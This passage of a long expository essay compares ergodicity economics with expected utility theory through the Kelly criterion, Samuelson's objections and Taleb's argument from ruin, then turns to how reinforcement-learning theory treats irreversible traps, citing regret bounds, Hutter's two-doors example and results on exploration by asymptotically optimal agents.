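If the steps are the same size at every level of wealth, v is linear. If they are proportional to wealth, v is the logarithm. If they are proportional to the square root of wealth, v is the square root, the utility function that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728. Each of these utility functions describes a way for wealth to fluctuate.

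Not every kind of wealth has an ergodicity transformation. The average drift per unit of time, a(x), must also satisfy

a(x) = b(x) · [k + b′(x)/2]

for some constant k. An investment with a proportional return passes this test, because a(x) and b(x) are both proportional to x. If the investor also earns a fixed salary or pays a fixed rent, a(x) contains a term that does not depend on x, and the test fails. The Kelly bettor who had to withdraw $2 after every bet fails it for the same reason. While she is rich the logarithm is a good approximation. It is worst when she is close to going broke.

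### The St Petersburg lottery

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described the lottery behind the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each result adds 50 cents to the expected payout (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4, …), so the total is infinite. The paradox is that a person who maximises expected wealth should therefore pay any price for a ticket, but according to Peters few people would pay more than $10.

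Cramer pointed out that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the seller has about a billion dollars, the expected payout falls to about $15. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the answer that became expected utility theory. He suggested that the value of an extra dollar to someone is inversely proportional to her wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The expected gain in log wealth from a ticket is finite.

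Peters uses no utility function. If a player with wealth w buys a ticket for c and the first head comes on toss n, her wealth changes by the factor (w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w. Over many rounds this happens in a share 1/2ⁿ of them, so her time-average growth rate is

g = Σ (1/2ⁿ) · ln[(w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w], summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

She should buy if g is positive. For a player with $100, g is zero at a price of about $4.36. The price is about $5.97 for a player with $1,000 and $10.94 for a millionaire. If the price is so high that an early head would leave her with nothing, one of the terms in g is minus infinity and she should refuse.

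This formula is also the expected change in Bernoulli's log utility, at least in the form Laplace later gave it, so both arguments lead to the same prices. Unlike the growth-rate argument, the utility argument also allows other functions. Bernoulli thought Cramer's square root would do about as well as his logarithm. With a square-root utility function, a player with $100 would pay up to about $5.33. Peters would call a price of $5 a mistake for her, since her growth rate would be about −0.6% a round. He also advises against saying that time averages justify log utility. In his view, the logarithm appears because wealth compounds, regardless of how the player feels about money.

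The argument's weak point is its assumption that the lottery compounds. Nicolaus Bernoulli's prizes are fixed sums of money, so if a player could buy the same ticket at the same price in every round, her wealth would follow additive dynamics. Her average payout would rise by about 50 cents each time the number of rounds doubled. It would typically pass $5 after about a thousand rounds and $10 after about a million, so with unlimited credit she could come out ahead at any price. To deal with this, Peters assumes that the player will face equivalent decisions again, with the same wealth and ticket price, and groups those rounds together. This assumption about her future replaces Daniel Bernoulli's assumption about her psychology.

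Peters relies on the same claim in his reply to Karl Menger. In 1934 Menger considered lotteries whose prizes grow so fast that even the expected log utility is infinite, and he concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Peters and Gell-Mann answer that the logarithm also falls without limit as the ticket price approaches the point where the smallest prize would leave the player with nothing. Under their criterion she should therefore pay any price below that point, even one that may leave her with a cent. Peters defends this by arguing that she can play equivalent lotteries as often as she likes and will recover any loss. He adds that the criterion does not apply if she can't, but few people with one cent left could count on being offered more such lotteries.

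### Risk aversion as a response to circumstances

If people maximise growth, the utility function an economist infers from someone's choices may really describe her circumstances. Peters labels linear utility "brave" and logarithmic utility "scared", and he points out that the same person will seem brave when her wealth changes additively and scared when it compounds. Abramowitz gives the example of a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction of her money at roulette. Her wealth changes multiplicatively, but the casino's does not, because her bets are not a fixed fraction of its wealth.

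Peters and Adamou show that the two theories recommend the same choices when a person's utility function happens to be the ergodicity transformation. When it is some other function, they say, she can expect to lose utility over time. Peters and the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme illustrate this in a 2025 article, *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. Their investor can borrow without interest to buy an asset whose price has an expected growth of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%. Her utility function is

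u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

where η measures risk aversion. It is linear at η = 0 and becomes the logarithm at η = 1. She maximises expected utility by investing 1.25/η times her wealth. At η = 1 this is the Kelly fraction, and her wealth grows by about 3.1% a year in the long run. At η = 0.4 she invests 3.125 times her wealth, and it shrinks by about 3.9% a year while its expected value rises by about 15.6%. Since she always prefers more money to less, her utility falls along with her wealth. This happens at any positive η below one half, where she stakes more than twice the Kelly fraction.

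Defenders of expected utility reply that the theory does not guarantee rising utility along a single path. The example is also less damaging for cautious investors, because at η = 2 the investor stakes half the Kelly fraction and her wealth still grows in the long run, only more slowly. Peters accepts that people may have good reasons to take less risk than would maximize growth, such as needing part of their money for something vital. He finds it very hard to think of a case where taking more risk would be beneficial. Yet in his own paper he mentions one of Daniel Bernoulli's examples, a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom. He might reasonably take a bet that lowers the growth rate of his wealth.

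Peters credits the idea of maximising growth to Kelly and, before him, to William Whitworth, who discussed gambles of this kind in 1870. Peters claims to add the question of ergodicity and the extension to other dynamics. Kelly had already treated additive dynamics separately, in the case of the husband who could not reinvest his winnings. Peters and Adamou turn this contrast into a general procedure, which can even lead to risk-seeking choices. In one of their examples, fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, so a person who becomes rich tends to stay rich. The ergodicity transformation is then exponential, and someone who maximises growth would appear to seek risk.

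The procedure also implies that a person's apparent η should rise by about 1 when the dynamics change from additive to multiplicative, whereas expected utility theorists usually assume that it stays the same. Experimenters have tested this prediction in the laboratory, most recently Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*.

The prediction is clearest when the experimenter fixes the dynamics. Gamblers often choose how their bets repeat, although Peters and Gell-Mann write that "we do not get to choose the mode of repetition". A bettor who stakes $10 every time has additive dynamics until her money runs out, and one who stakes 10% of her wealth has multiplicative dynamics, even if they bet on the same coin. A bettor's dynamics therefore depend partly on her policy, so she cannot simply derive her objective from them before she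 has chosen how to bet.

### Taleb's argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, uses the distinction between ensemble and time averages to argue against taking any risk of ruin. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he imagines 100 people who go to a casino. We can estimate the casino's edge from their combined results. But one person who goes back day after day can't use that estimate to predict what will happen to her, because if she is ruined on day 28, "there is no day 29".

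Suppose each visit carries a 1% chance of ruin. If 100 people go once each, on average one of them is ruined, but one person who goes 100 times has a 63% chance of ruin. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which Taleb wrote with several colleagues, extends this to dangers that threaten everyone. Even a risk of one in ten thousand leads to almost certain ruin if people take it often enough, so the paper advises treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

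The arithmetic is right for a constant hazard and endless repetition, but the advice is too simple for someone who must choose between risks. At a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, she has an even chance of surviving about 6,900 exposures, a hundred times as many as at 1%. If she treats ruin as inevitable in both cases, she loses her reason to prefer the smaller risk. Ruin is also no longer certain if the hazard falls fast enough over time.

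Taleb credits Peters with showing that many paradoxes disappear once we consider time, but their arguments concern different problems. Taleb's gambler reaches an absorbing state, which would trap her even if her winnings added up instead of compounding. The gains and losses of Peters's coin player compound, but as Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge, she can never go bankrupt. Extending the horizon makes the expected value reflect the danger of absorption, as it did for the delivery robot, but makes it more misleading for Peters's coin.

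The two arguments agree when a gamble can multiply wealth by zero. Someone who maximises growth under multiplicative dynamics will refuse any such gamble, as the Kelly bettor does and as Taleb advises. Under additive dynamics, zero has no special status in the transformation v(x) = x. The 51% gambler with 10 units will end up either broke, about two times in three, or richer than if she had sat out. Neither betting nor sitting out is nearly certain to leave her richer than the other, so Peters and Adamou's criterion does not rank them. Their conditions exclude this case by requiring every path to have the same long-run growth rate.

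Their exponential example has a barrier too: transformed wealth, v, can fall to a level at which actual wealth would be minus infinity. When they calculate the distribution of wealth, they keep only the paths that never reach this barrier. With the values in their illustration, about 6.6% of all paths would eventually reach it. The risk-seeking behaviour they call growth-optimal is therefore optimal only on the paths that never do.

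## The expected-utility reply

Unlike Peters and Adamou's criterion, expected utility theory can determine whether the 51% gambler with 10 units should play, once she has said how good or bad each outcome would be for her. Economists who defend the theory also deny that it assumes anything about ergodicity.

### What the axioms require

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. She can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). In that case, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both have the same chance of yielding some third thing instead (independence).

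Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she maximised the expected value of some utility function. We can construct hers by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Her utility for an outcome in between, such as $100, is the probability p at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By independence, we can replace every outcome of a complicated gamble with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. The gamble's expected utility is then its overall chance of yielding the best outcome, and she prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher chance.

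This answers Peters's complaint that nobody lives in many universes at once. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that a person need not receive the expected utility of a gamble, and that the gamble may have no outcome with that utility. Expected utility summarises her preferences before she knows the outcome. It applies to a single choice by a single person, and none of the four conditions involves repetition.

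When events unfold over time, an outcome can be a whole life history, including the day on which someone goes broke. The dynamics determine how probable each history is, so expected-utility theory can treat one toss of Peters's coin and two tosses as different gambles. Suppose a woman with $100 needs $200 by tomorrow and has no other use for money. One toss can't get her to $200, but two tosses give her a one in four chance of $225, so she should refuse the first offer and accept the second. In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, Rao (2021) objects that a growth criterion can't distinguish the two offers, because both produce the same long-run path when repeated.

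Real people often violate the independence condition. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Doctor and colleagues accept that such results refute expected utility as a description of behaviour, and they note that many economists now prefer generalisations such as prospect theory. Expected utility is easier to defend as advice on how to choose consistently.

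### Samuelson's lunch bet

Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the long run does not change what a person should want. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

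Over 100 tosses he would come out ahead if he called at least 34 correctly, and his chance of calling fewer is only about one in 2,300. Samuelson replied that he could also lose as much as $10,000, and that an expected-utility maximiser has to weigh every outcome by its utility as well as its probability. He then proved that if someone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she might reach, she should refuse any sequence of such bets. She would refuse the last toss whatever she had won or lost by then, so 100 tosses are worse for her than 99, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

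The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned that a long sequence may be acceptable if she would take single bets once she was richer, and if losses when she is poor are not infinitely bad. Someone with log utility would accept even the single bet if she had more than $200.

Refusing the bet at every level of wealth implies extreme caution about larger bets. If gaining $200 always adds less utility than losing $100 takes away, the value of an extra dollar must fall by more than half with every $300 she gains (assuming it never rises). No gain, however large, can then make up for a loss of $600, so she would refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning any sum. Rao raises this problem, which the economist Matthew Rabin made famous, against utility functions in general. Samuelson's theorem is correct, but his colleague may have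 had inconsistent preferences, or have disliked small losses in a way that a utility function for wealth doesn't capture.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. It resembles Peters and Adamou's criterion, except that they require a probability close to one. Suppose gamble X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while gamble Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. The rule ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z. But it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better unless X wins $1 and Z loses $1, which happens only 26% of the time. The rankings are therefore circular. Such circles are harder to construct when the required probability is higher, and impossible when it is one. Peters and Adamou avoid Samuelson's circle in this way, but only for an endless game.

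### Power utility at every horizon

In 1971 Samuelson wrote about the Kelly criterion. According to the lecture notes *7i coin flip games* by Fight Finance, he used an investment that turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. Its expected value grows by 50% a round, but a typical investor loses 10% a round. Samuelson had therefore described the effect in Peters's coin toss 40 years before Peters did.

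In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up with more wealth, and more utility, in a long enough game. He denied that this makes the Kelly stake optimal, or even approximately optimal, for any finite number of rounds. His counterexample was power utility, the family of functions in which η measures risk aversion.

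Suppose an investor stakes the same fraction of her wealth in every round, and r is the factor by which a round multiplies her wealth. Her expected utility after T rounds depends on the expected value of W^(1−η). Because the rounds are independent, this equals

W₀^(1−η) · (E[r^(1−η)])^T.

The number of rounds appears only as an exponent, so the stake that is best for one round is also best for a thousand. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p and loses with probability q, the best stake is

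f = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = (p/q)^(1/η).

With p = 0.6, this gives the Kelly stake of 20% when η = 1. The stake is about 10% when η = 2 and 38% when η = ½, however long the game lasts.

Samuelson later illustrated the disagreement in letters to Ziemba with three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, for whom η is ½, 1 and 2. They can hold cash or a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Ziemba gives the best stake for each investor, and the table adds the guaranteed sum each would accept instead of investing $100 for one round, first at their own best stake and then at Dick's, which is the Kelly stake.

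| Investor | Best stake | Growth per round | Sure sum at own stake | Sure sum at Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (η = ½) | 100% | 0% | $156.25 | $140.63 |
| Dick (η = 1) | 50% | 25% | $125.00 | $125.00 |
| Harriet (η = 2) | 22% | 18% | $111.11 | $100.00 |

Switching to Dick's stake for one round lowers Tom's or Harriet's expected utility as much as throwing away a tenth of their money. The loss compounds, so ten rounds at Dick's stake are as bad for Harriet as throwing away 65% of her money and then investing in her own way. After 100 rounds, Dick has a 96% chance of being richer than Harriet, and this probability tends to one as the rounds continue, but Harriet's loss from copying him also keeps growing.

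Harriet would be no better off at Dick's stake than if she kept her $100 in cash, because a rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of 1 here, as in the even-money game. If the rival never bets, the ratio is the inverse of the Kelly bettor's growth, and Harriet wants to keep that inverse low.

Harriet's preference looks strange over a long game. After 100 rounds at Dick's stake, the median investor has multiplied her money about five billion times, and only about one in 2,300 has lost any. Yet Harriet is indifferent between playing and keeping her $100, because of a few extremely unlucky investors. More than half of the expected value of 1/W comes from those who throw at most 20 heads, about one in 1.8 billion, and finish with less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If she were guaranteed to finish with at least $1, she would value the 100 rounds at about $10,000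 instead of $100. These unlucky investors distort her expected utility much as a few lucky players distort the expected wealth in Peters's coin toss. Samuelson's mathematics is right, but few people would want to apply Harriet's utility function to wealth this close to zero.

Over many rounds, log wealth comes to look like a bell curve, and some economists hoped to use a related shortcut: ranking portfolios by only the average and variance of that curve. In 1974 Samuelson and the economist Robert Merton argued in *Fallacy of the Log-Normal Approximation to Optimal Portfolio Decision Making* that this approximation can fail badly. For example, it implies that 100 rounds at Dick's stake are worth only $18 to Harriet, when the correct value is $100. The bell curve describes ordinary results well, but her expected utility depends on the extremes, where small errors in probability matter a great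 deal.

Samuelson restated his case in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a paper written in words of one syllable. He began by granting that someone who maximises mean log wealth over N plays will, "with odds that go to one as N soars", beat someone who follows their own taste for risk.

### What the Kelly school concedes

Ziemba answered Samuelson in 2016, after the investment firm Fidelity asked him to explain Samuelson's objections. He agrees that the Kelly criterion maximises only log utility, and says its supporters never claimed otherwise. He notes that Thorp and Robert Whitley proved in 1972 that different concave utility functions lead to different decisions. He also agrees that a Kelly bettor can lose most of her money however many favourable bets she makes, as his own simulations show. Ziemba quotes the economist Michael Stutzer, who says that Samuelson was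 probably attacking a claim by Latané, and that later readers wrongly used his criticism against sounder results about growth.

Ziemba defends the long-run argument with a 1993 result by the engineer David Luenberger. Luenberger considered investors who judge an infinite sequence of wealth levels and don't care about changes to any finite number of them. He showed that some of these investors must rank strategies by expected log wealth, while others trade off the average of log wealth against its variance. The result gives the growth criterion a foundation outside expected utility. But these investors are indifferent to anything that happens within a human lifetime, and Ziemba admits that the result has little to do with most uses of the Kelly criterion.

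Markowitz identified the disagreement more precisely as one about what a person's utility depends on. As the game gets longer, the Kelly strategy does not approach the best one if her utility is a fixed function of her final wealth, but it does if her utility depends on the growth rate she achieves. By the law of large numbers, each strategy's growth rate settles at a single value over a long game, so she faces little risk and should choose the strategy with the highest rate.

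After 1,000 rounds, an investor who finishes with $10 million has a growth rate only 0.23 percentage points a round higher than one who finishes with $1 million. That difference is small to someone who cares only about growth rates, but not to someone who plans to spend the money. A theorem about long games cannot prove either of them right.

The Kelly school has a stronger case against people who stake too much. Tom puts everything into the stock and has a growth rate of zero, and Ziemba says he will eventually go bankrupt. If he starts with $100, he has less than a cent as soon as tails outnumber heads by seven, which is certain to happen. Peters complains that expected-utility theory "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour" because people can choose any utility function. An expected-utility theorist can only reply that Tom's choice is right if he really has the preferences his utility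 function describes, and that most people do not have them.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Economists have made many of the same objections to Peters, sometimes angrily. Roger Farmer, who studies non-ergodic behaviour in economic models, was an early critic. In *The Peters Paradox*, he points out that the tosses of Peters's coin are ergodic, since the share of heads settles at one half, although the player's wealth is not ergodic. In his view, the gap between average and typical wealth is just an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the logarithm is less than the logarithm of the average. The inequality does explain the gap, which already exists after one toss. But Peters asked whether average or typical wealth should guide the player, and the answer does not follow from the inequality.

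In their criticism, published in *Nature Physics* in December 2020, Doctor, Wakker and Wang gave a counterexample with two processes that start from $10,000 and last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because it loses 3 factors of ten per round, while B loses about 19 on average.

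Almost everyone would choose B for three rounds, but in an endless game A leaves more money. B's disaster happens about once every 10,000 rounds, and it divides wealth by ten 200,000 times when earlier gains have multiplied it by ten only about 10,000 times. The example shows that growth rates can mislead over a short horizon, as Samuelson had argued. It is equally awkward for log utility, which also ranks A above B.

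Doctor and colleagues also observe that people care about when they can spend their money, for instance while they are raising children, and that some outcomes have no growth rate. In a reply in the same issue, Peters (2020) saw little disagreement with them. Doctor and colleagues are right on their main point, that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. Peters's warning still applies to anyone who treats expected *wealth* as a forecast of what will happen to them.

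Rao accepts that ergodicity economics offers an interesting way to choose the shape of a utility function, but asks why everyone should want to maximise a growth rate, as a professional gambler might. Someone playing poker with friends might not want to. He adds that Peters has not removed psychology from economics, because Peters still makes the psychological assumptions that people care about growth and judge probabilities correctly.

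In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (June 2023), the economist Alexis Akira Toda makes a harsher accusation. He argues that the programme has produced few testable predictions and therefore fails Karl Popper's test of falsifiability. But he grants one exception. In the standard choice between a risky and a safe asset, ergodicity economics predicts that everyone will hold the Kelly portfolio, whereas expected utility theory predicts only that people will hold some multiple of it, which depends on their risk aversion. Ergodicity economics therefore makes the more specific prediction in this case. Experimenters have since tested other predictions of ergodicity economics.

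Toda's other challenge is more serious. He describes a person who earns an income in youth, middle age and retirement, and has to decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. He writes that any competent doctoral student could solve this problem with standard theory, but that nobody has shown how ergodicity economics would solve it. In the 2024 revision of his paper, he repeats the challenge and says he has seen little progress. Peters and Adamou's ergodicity transformation does not exist for income such as a fixed salary, so Toda has identified a real gap. He also acknowledges that Samuelson's objection will not persuade people who already reject expected utility.

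In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (September 2023), Ford and Kay described ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), who include Peters and Adamou, replied in the same journal. They read Ford and Kay as claiming that ergodicity economics works only when no measurable uncertainty is left, and answered that uncertainty is large in the situations the theory describes. They also cited experiments in which the predictions of ergodicity economics differ from those of expected utility theory.

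Whether uncertainty disappears depends on what we measure. After 100 rounds at Dick's stake, the standard deviation of an investor's growth rate is only 7 percentage points (in log terms), compared with 69 after one round. But her wealth has become far less certain, and a change of one standard deviation now multiplies or divides it by 1,024. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right that plenty of uncertainty remains. Ford and Kay are still right about psychology, because someone who ignores this uncertainty and looks only at the growth rate is expressing a preference, just as Harriet is when she takes it into account.

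### The utility of ruin

In expected utility theory, ruin is an outcome like any other, and someone has to say how bad it is. Suppose a gamble raises a person's wealth from w to W but has a probability ε of ruining her. She should accept it if

ε < [u(W) − u(w)] / [u(W) − u(ruin)].

If she has log utility and ruin means zero wealth, u(ruin) is minus infinity, so she refuses any risk of ruin, as the Kelly bettor does. With a square-root utility function, zero wealth has a utility of zero. If she had $100, she would then accept almost a 50% chance of ruin for a chance to have $400, and almost 90% for a chance to have $10,000. If utility also has an upper limit, some chances of ruin are too high for her to accept for any prize. With u(x) = x/(x + 100), for example, she would never accept more than a 50% chance of losing her $100, however large the prize.

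The 51% gambler with 10 units can use the same method. If she plays forever, she has a 67% chance of ruin and a 33% chance of growing rich without limit. With log utility, she should not play. With square-root utility, she should play if she can continue long enough, because the possible gain grows without limit. With u(x) = x/(x + 10), her 10 units are worth 0.5 if she keeps them and about 0.33 if she bets forever, so she should keep them.

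*The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) simulated 10,000 people who started with $100 and tossed a coin 100 times, winning $50 on heads and losing $40 on tails. They finished with $602 on average, and 87% of them made a profit, but 5,433 fell below zero at some point. Collins notes that someone with log utility would reject this gamble if falling to zero ruined her. Even if she could go into debt during the game and settle at the end, she would have about a 10% chance of finishing below zero.

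An infinitely bad outcome breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. If a person prefers $101 to $100 and $100 to ruin, continuity implies that some gamble between $101 and ruin is as good to her as $100. She must therefore accept a small enough chance of ruin in return for a single dollar. Anyone who thinks, as Taleb does, that no gain can justify any risk of ruin must reject continuity. Defenders of the condition can answer that people risk their lives for small gains whenever they cross a busy road to reach a cheaper shop. This is a good reply for one person's everyday risks, but less convincing when the risk is to everyone or must be taken repeatedly.

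Giving ruin a finite utility can also encourage recklessness in people close to ruin. In his 1971 paper, Samuelson found that if utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed stake is optimal. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's when wealth is low, because there is little utility left to lose, and less when wealth is high, because there is little left to gain.

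Death and bankruptcy often involve more than having no money. Rao models problems in which the probability of such an event changes over time. He says he often has to assume a value for "exiting" to make the models match people's choices, and he is unsure how ergodicity economics could include this value.

The economist Charles Jones's model of AI, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how much depends on these assumptions. In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI, and then stops for good. Consumption and the risk of extinction then stay at c = c₀e^(gT) and zero, where g is the growth rate. If δ is the annual risk and extinction has a utility of zero, society maximises

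e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI adds g·c·u′(c) to the utility of survivors, but it puts all of their utility, u(c), at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, and at these rates society should stop when it reaches 10. With log utility, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With η = 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, so society should stop after about 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. With η = 3, it should stop after about 2.4 years.

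A gambler with log utility would never take any risk of zero wealth, but a society with log utility can accept a one in three chance of extinction in Jones's model. This is because Jones gives extinction its own utility, instead of treating it as zero consumption, and measures the value of being alive relative to that. If extinction had a utility of −4 instead of 0, on a scale where life today is worth 6, a society with log utility would never start using AI. Nor would it start if the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, whatever the value of η.

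## How reinforcement learning treats states that cannot be left

Expected-utility theory can account for a risk of ruin once someone has specified how likely ruin is and how bad it would be. But a robot in an unfamiliar building may not know which of its actions are dangerous. Most researchers in reinforcement learning keep expected reward as the objective and treat traps as a learning problem, asking how an agent can find out where they are without falling into one.

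### Why learners need a way back

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, so its regret stays low only if it can recover from them. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how regret depends on the time that recovery takes. They define the *diameter* D of an MDP by taking the two states that are hardest to travel between and counting the steps that the fastest policy needs on average. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps track of every MDP that is statistically plausible given its observations, and acts as if it were in the most favourable one. If there are S states and A actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret after T steps is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

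34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. Suppose a repair crew returns a wrecked delivery robot to service after about 1,000 steps. D is then at least about 1,000, and the robot can still learn its job, though slowly. Without a crew, D is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

No algorithm can remove this dependence on D. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any learner there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), provided T is at least DSA. After DSA steps, this is 0.015·T, or 1.5% of the highest possible reward. With a larger diameter, a learner can lose reward at that rate for longer.

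UCRL2's optimism is also dangerous where there are traps, because it favors untried actions that might lead to high-reward states, even when those actions might lead into a trap instead.

Other researchers assume that someone resets the agent at the end of each episode, as in a simulator or a board game. Kosoy describes a variant with no reset, in which each episode's regret compares the agent with the best policy starting from the same state. An agent that fell into a trap in the first episode then has no regret in the second, because the best policy could not have escaped either. Kosoy adds that an algorithm with low regret of this kind in a broad enough class of worlds eventually enters every trap it encounters.

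### Two doors

An example from Marcus Hutter's theory of universal agents shows why some such assumption is necessary. An agent faces two identical doors and cannot come back out once it has gone through one. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it will always receive 0. In world L the good door is on the left, and in world R it is on the right.

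Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left door. It sees exactly the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so p has to be the same in both. Over T steps its expected regret is

(1 − p)·T in world L and p·T in world R.

The regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, however long the agent continues. So no learner's average regret can vanish in both worlds. A learner minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin to choose a door, which gives an average regret of one half in each world. Waiting outside doesn't help, because the agent earns nothing there and learns nothing about the doors.

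Prediction is easier in this respect because someone who guesses the next symbol in a sequence sees the right answer whatever she guessed, so a wrong guess affects only that round. Hutter proved limits on the total loss of an ideal predictor, but his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that similar limits "can hold for no active agent".

An agent would face this problem under any sensible objective, not just expected reward, because it would want the good door but have no way of identifying it. Prior knowledge would help. An agent that is 90% sure the left door is good can open it and accept a 10% chance of being wrong, but its success then depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

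### Exploring until something breaks

A weaker goal requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Theorists call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if it meets this goal with probability one in every world that a computer could simulate. An agent that opened the wrong door still meets it, because zero reward is now the best it can get.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this modest goal is dangerous. The proof assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent close to the maximum reward for ever. Suppose the agent regularly passes a lever, pulls it five times and then never pulls it again. Some computable world behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth pull, and afterwards gives the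 maximum reward for ever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it would also stop after five pulls in the second world. It would then always fall well short of what it could have had there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pulling the lever for ever, and the same argument applies to any computable plan of any fixed length.

Some of those plans may be deadly. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, repeating it for ever makes destruction certain. The agent can avoid this only if, from some time onwards, it is never again in a recognisable situation where a fixed plan could destroy it with probability at least ε. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose all means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability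 to act, and they note that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some cases, since an agent that permanently fenced off the one cliff in its world would also count as incapacitated. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. Most importantly, it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world, including contrived ones where the sixth pull of a lever opens the gates of heaven. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tested this, he was not asymptotically optimal. An agent whose designers can rule out such worlds does not have to keep pulling the lever.

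A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, assigns a probability to every computable world and maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with a simpler agent that chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. If the uncertain action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will still get only ½ per step from then on.

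This kind of caution depends on the agent's beliefs, which can be far too pessimistic and which experience may not correct. Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. An agent with this belief has little reason to test it. According to Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI explores too little under any universal prior and keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

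Experience can also make an agent too confident. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that AIXI, as long as it survives in a risky world, becomes increasingly sure that the world is safe, because it can never learn from its own death. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a safe world and to one with a 1% chance of death at each step. If it is still alive after 500 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous world at about 0.65%. Each update is correct by Bayes's rule, but an agent that survives the dangerous world by luck reaches the same conclusion as one that was never at risk.

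### Going only where return is possible

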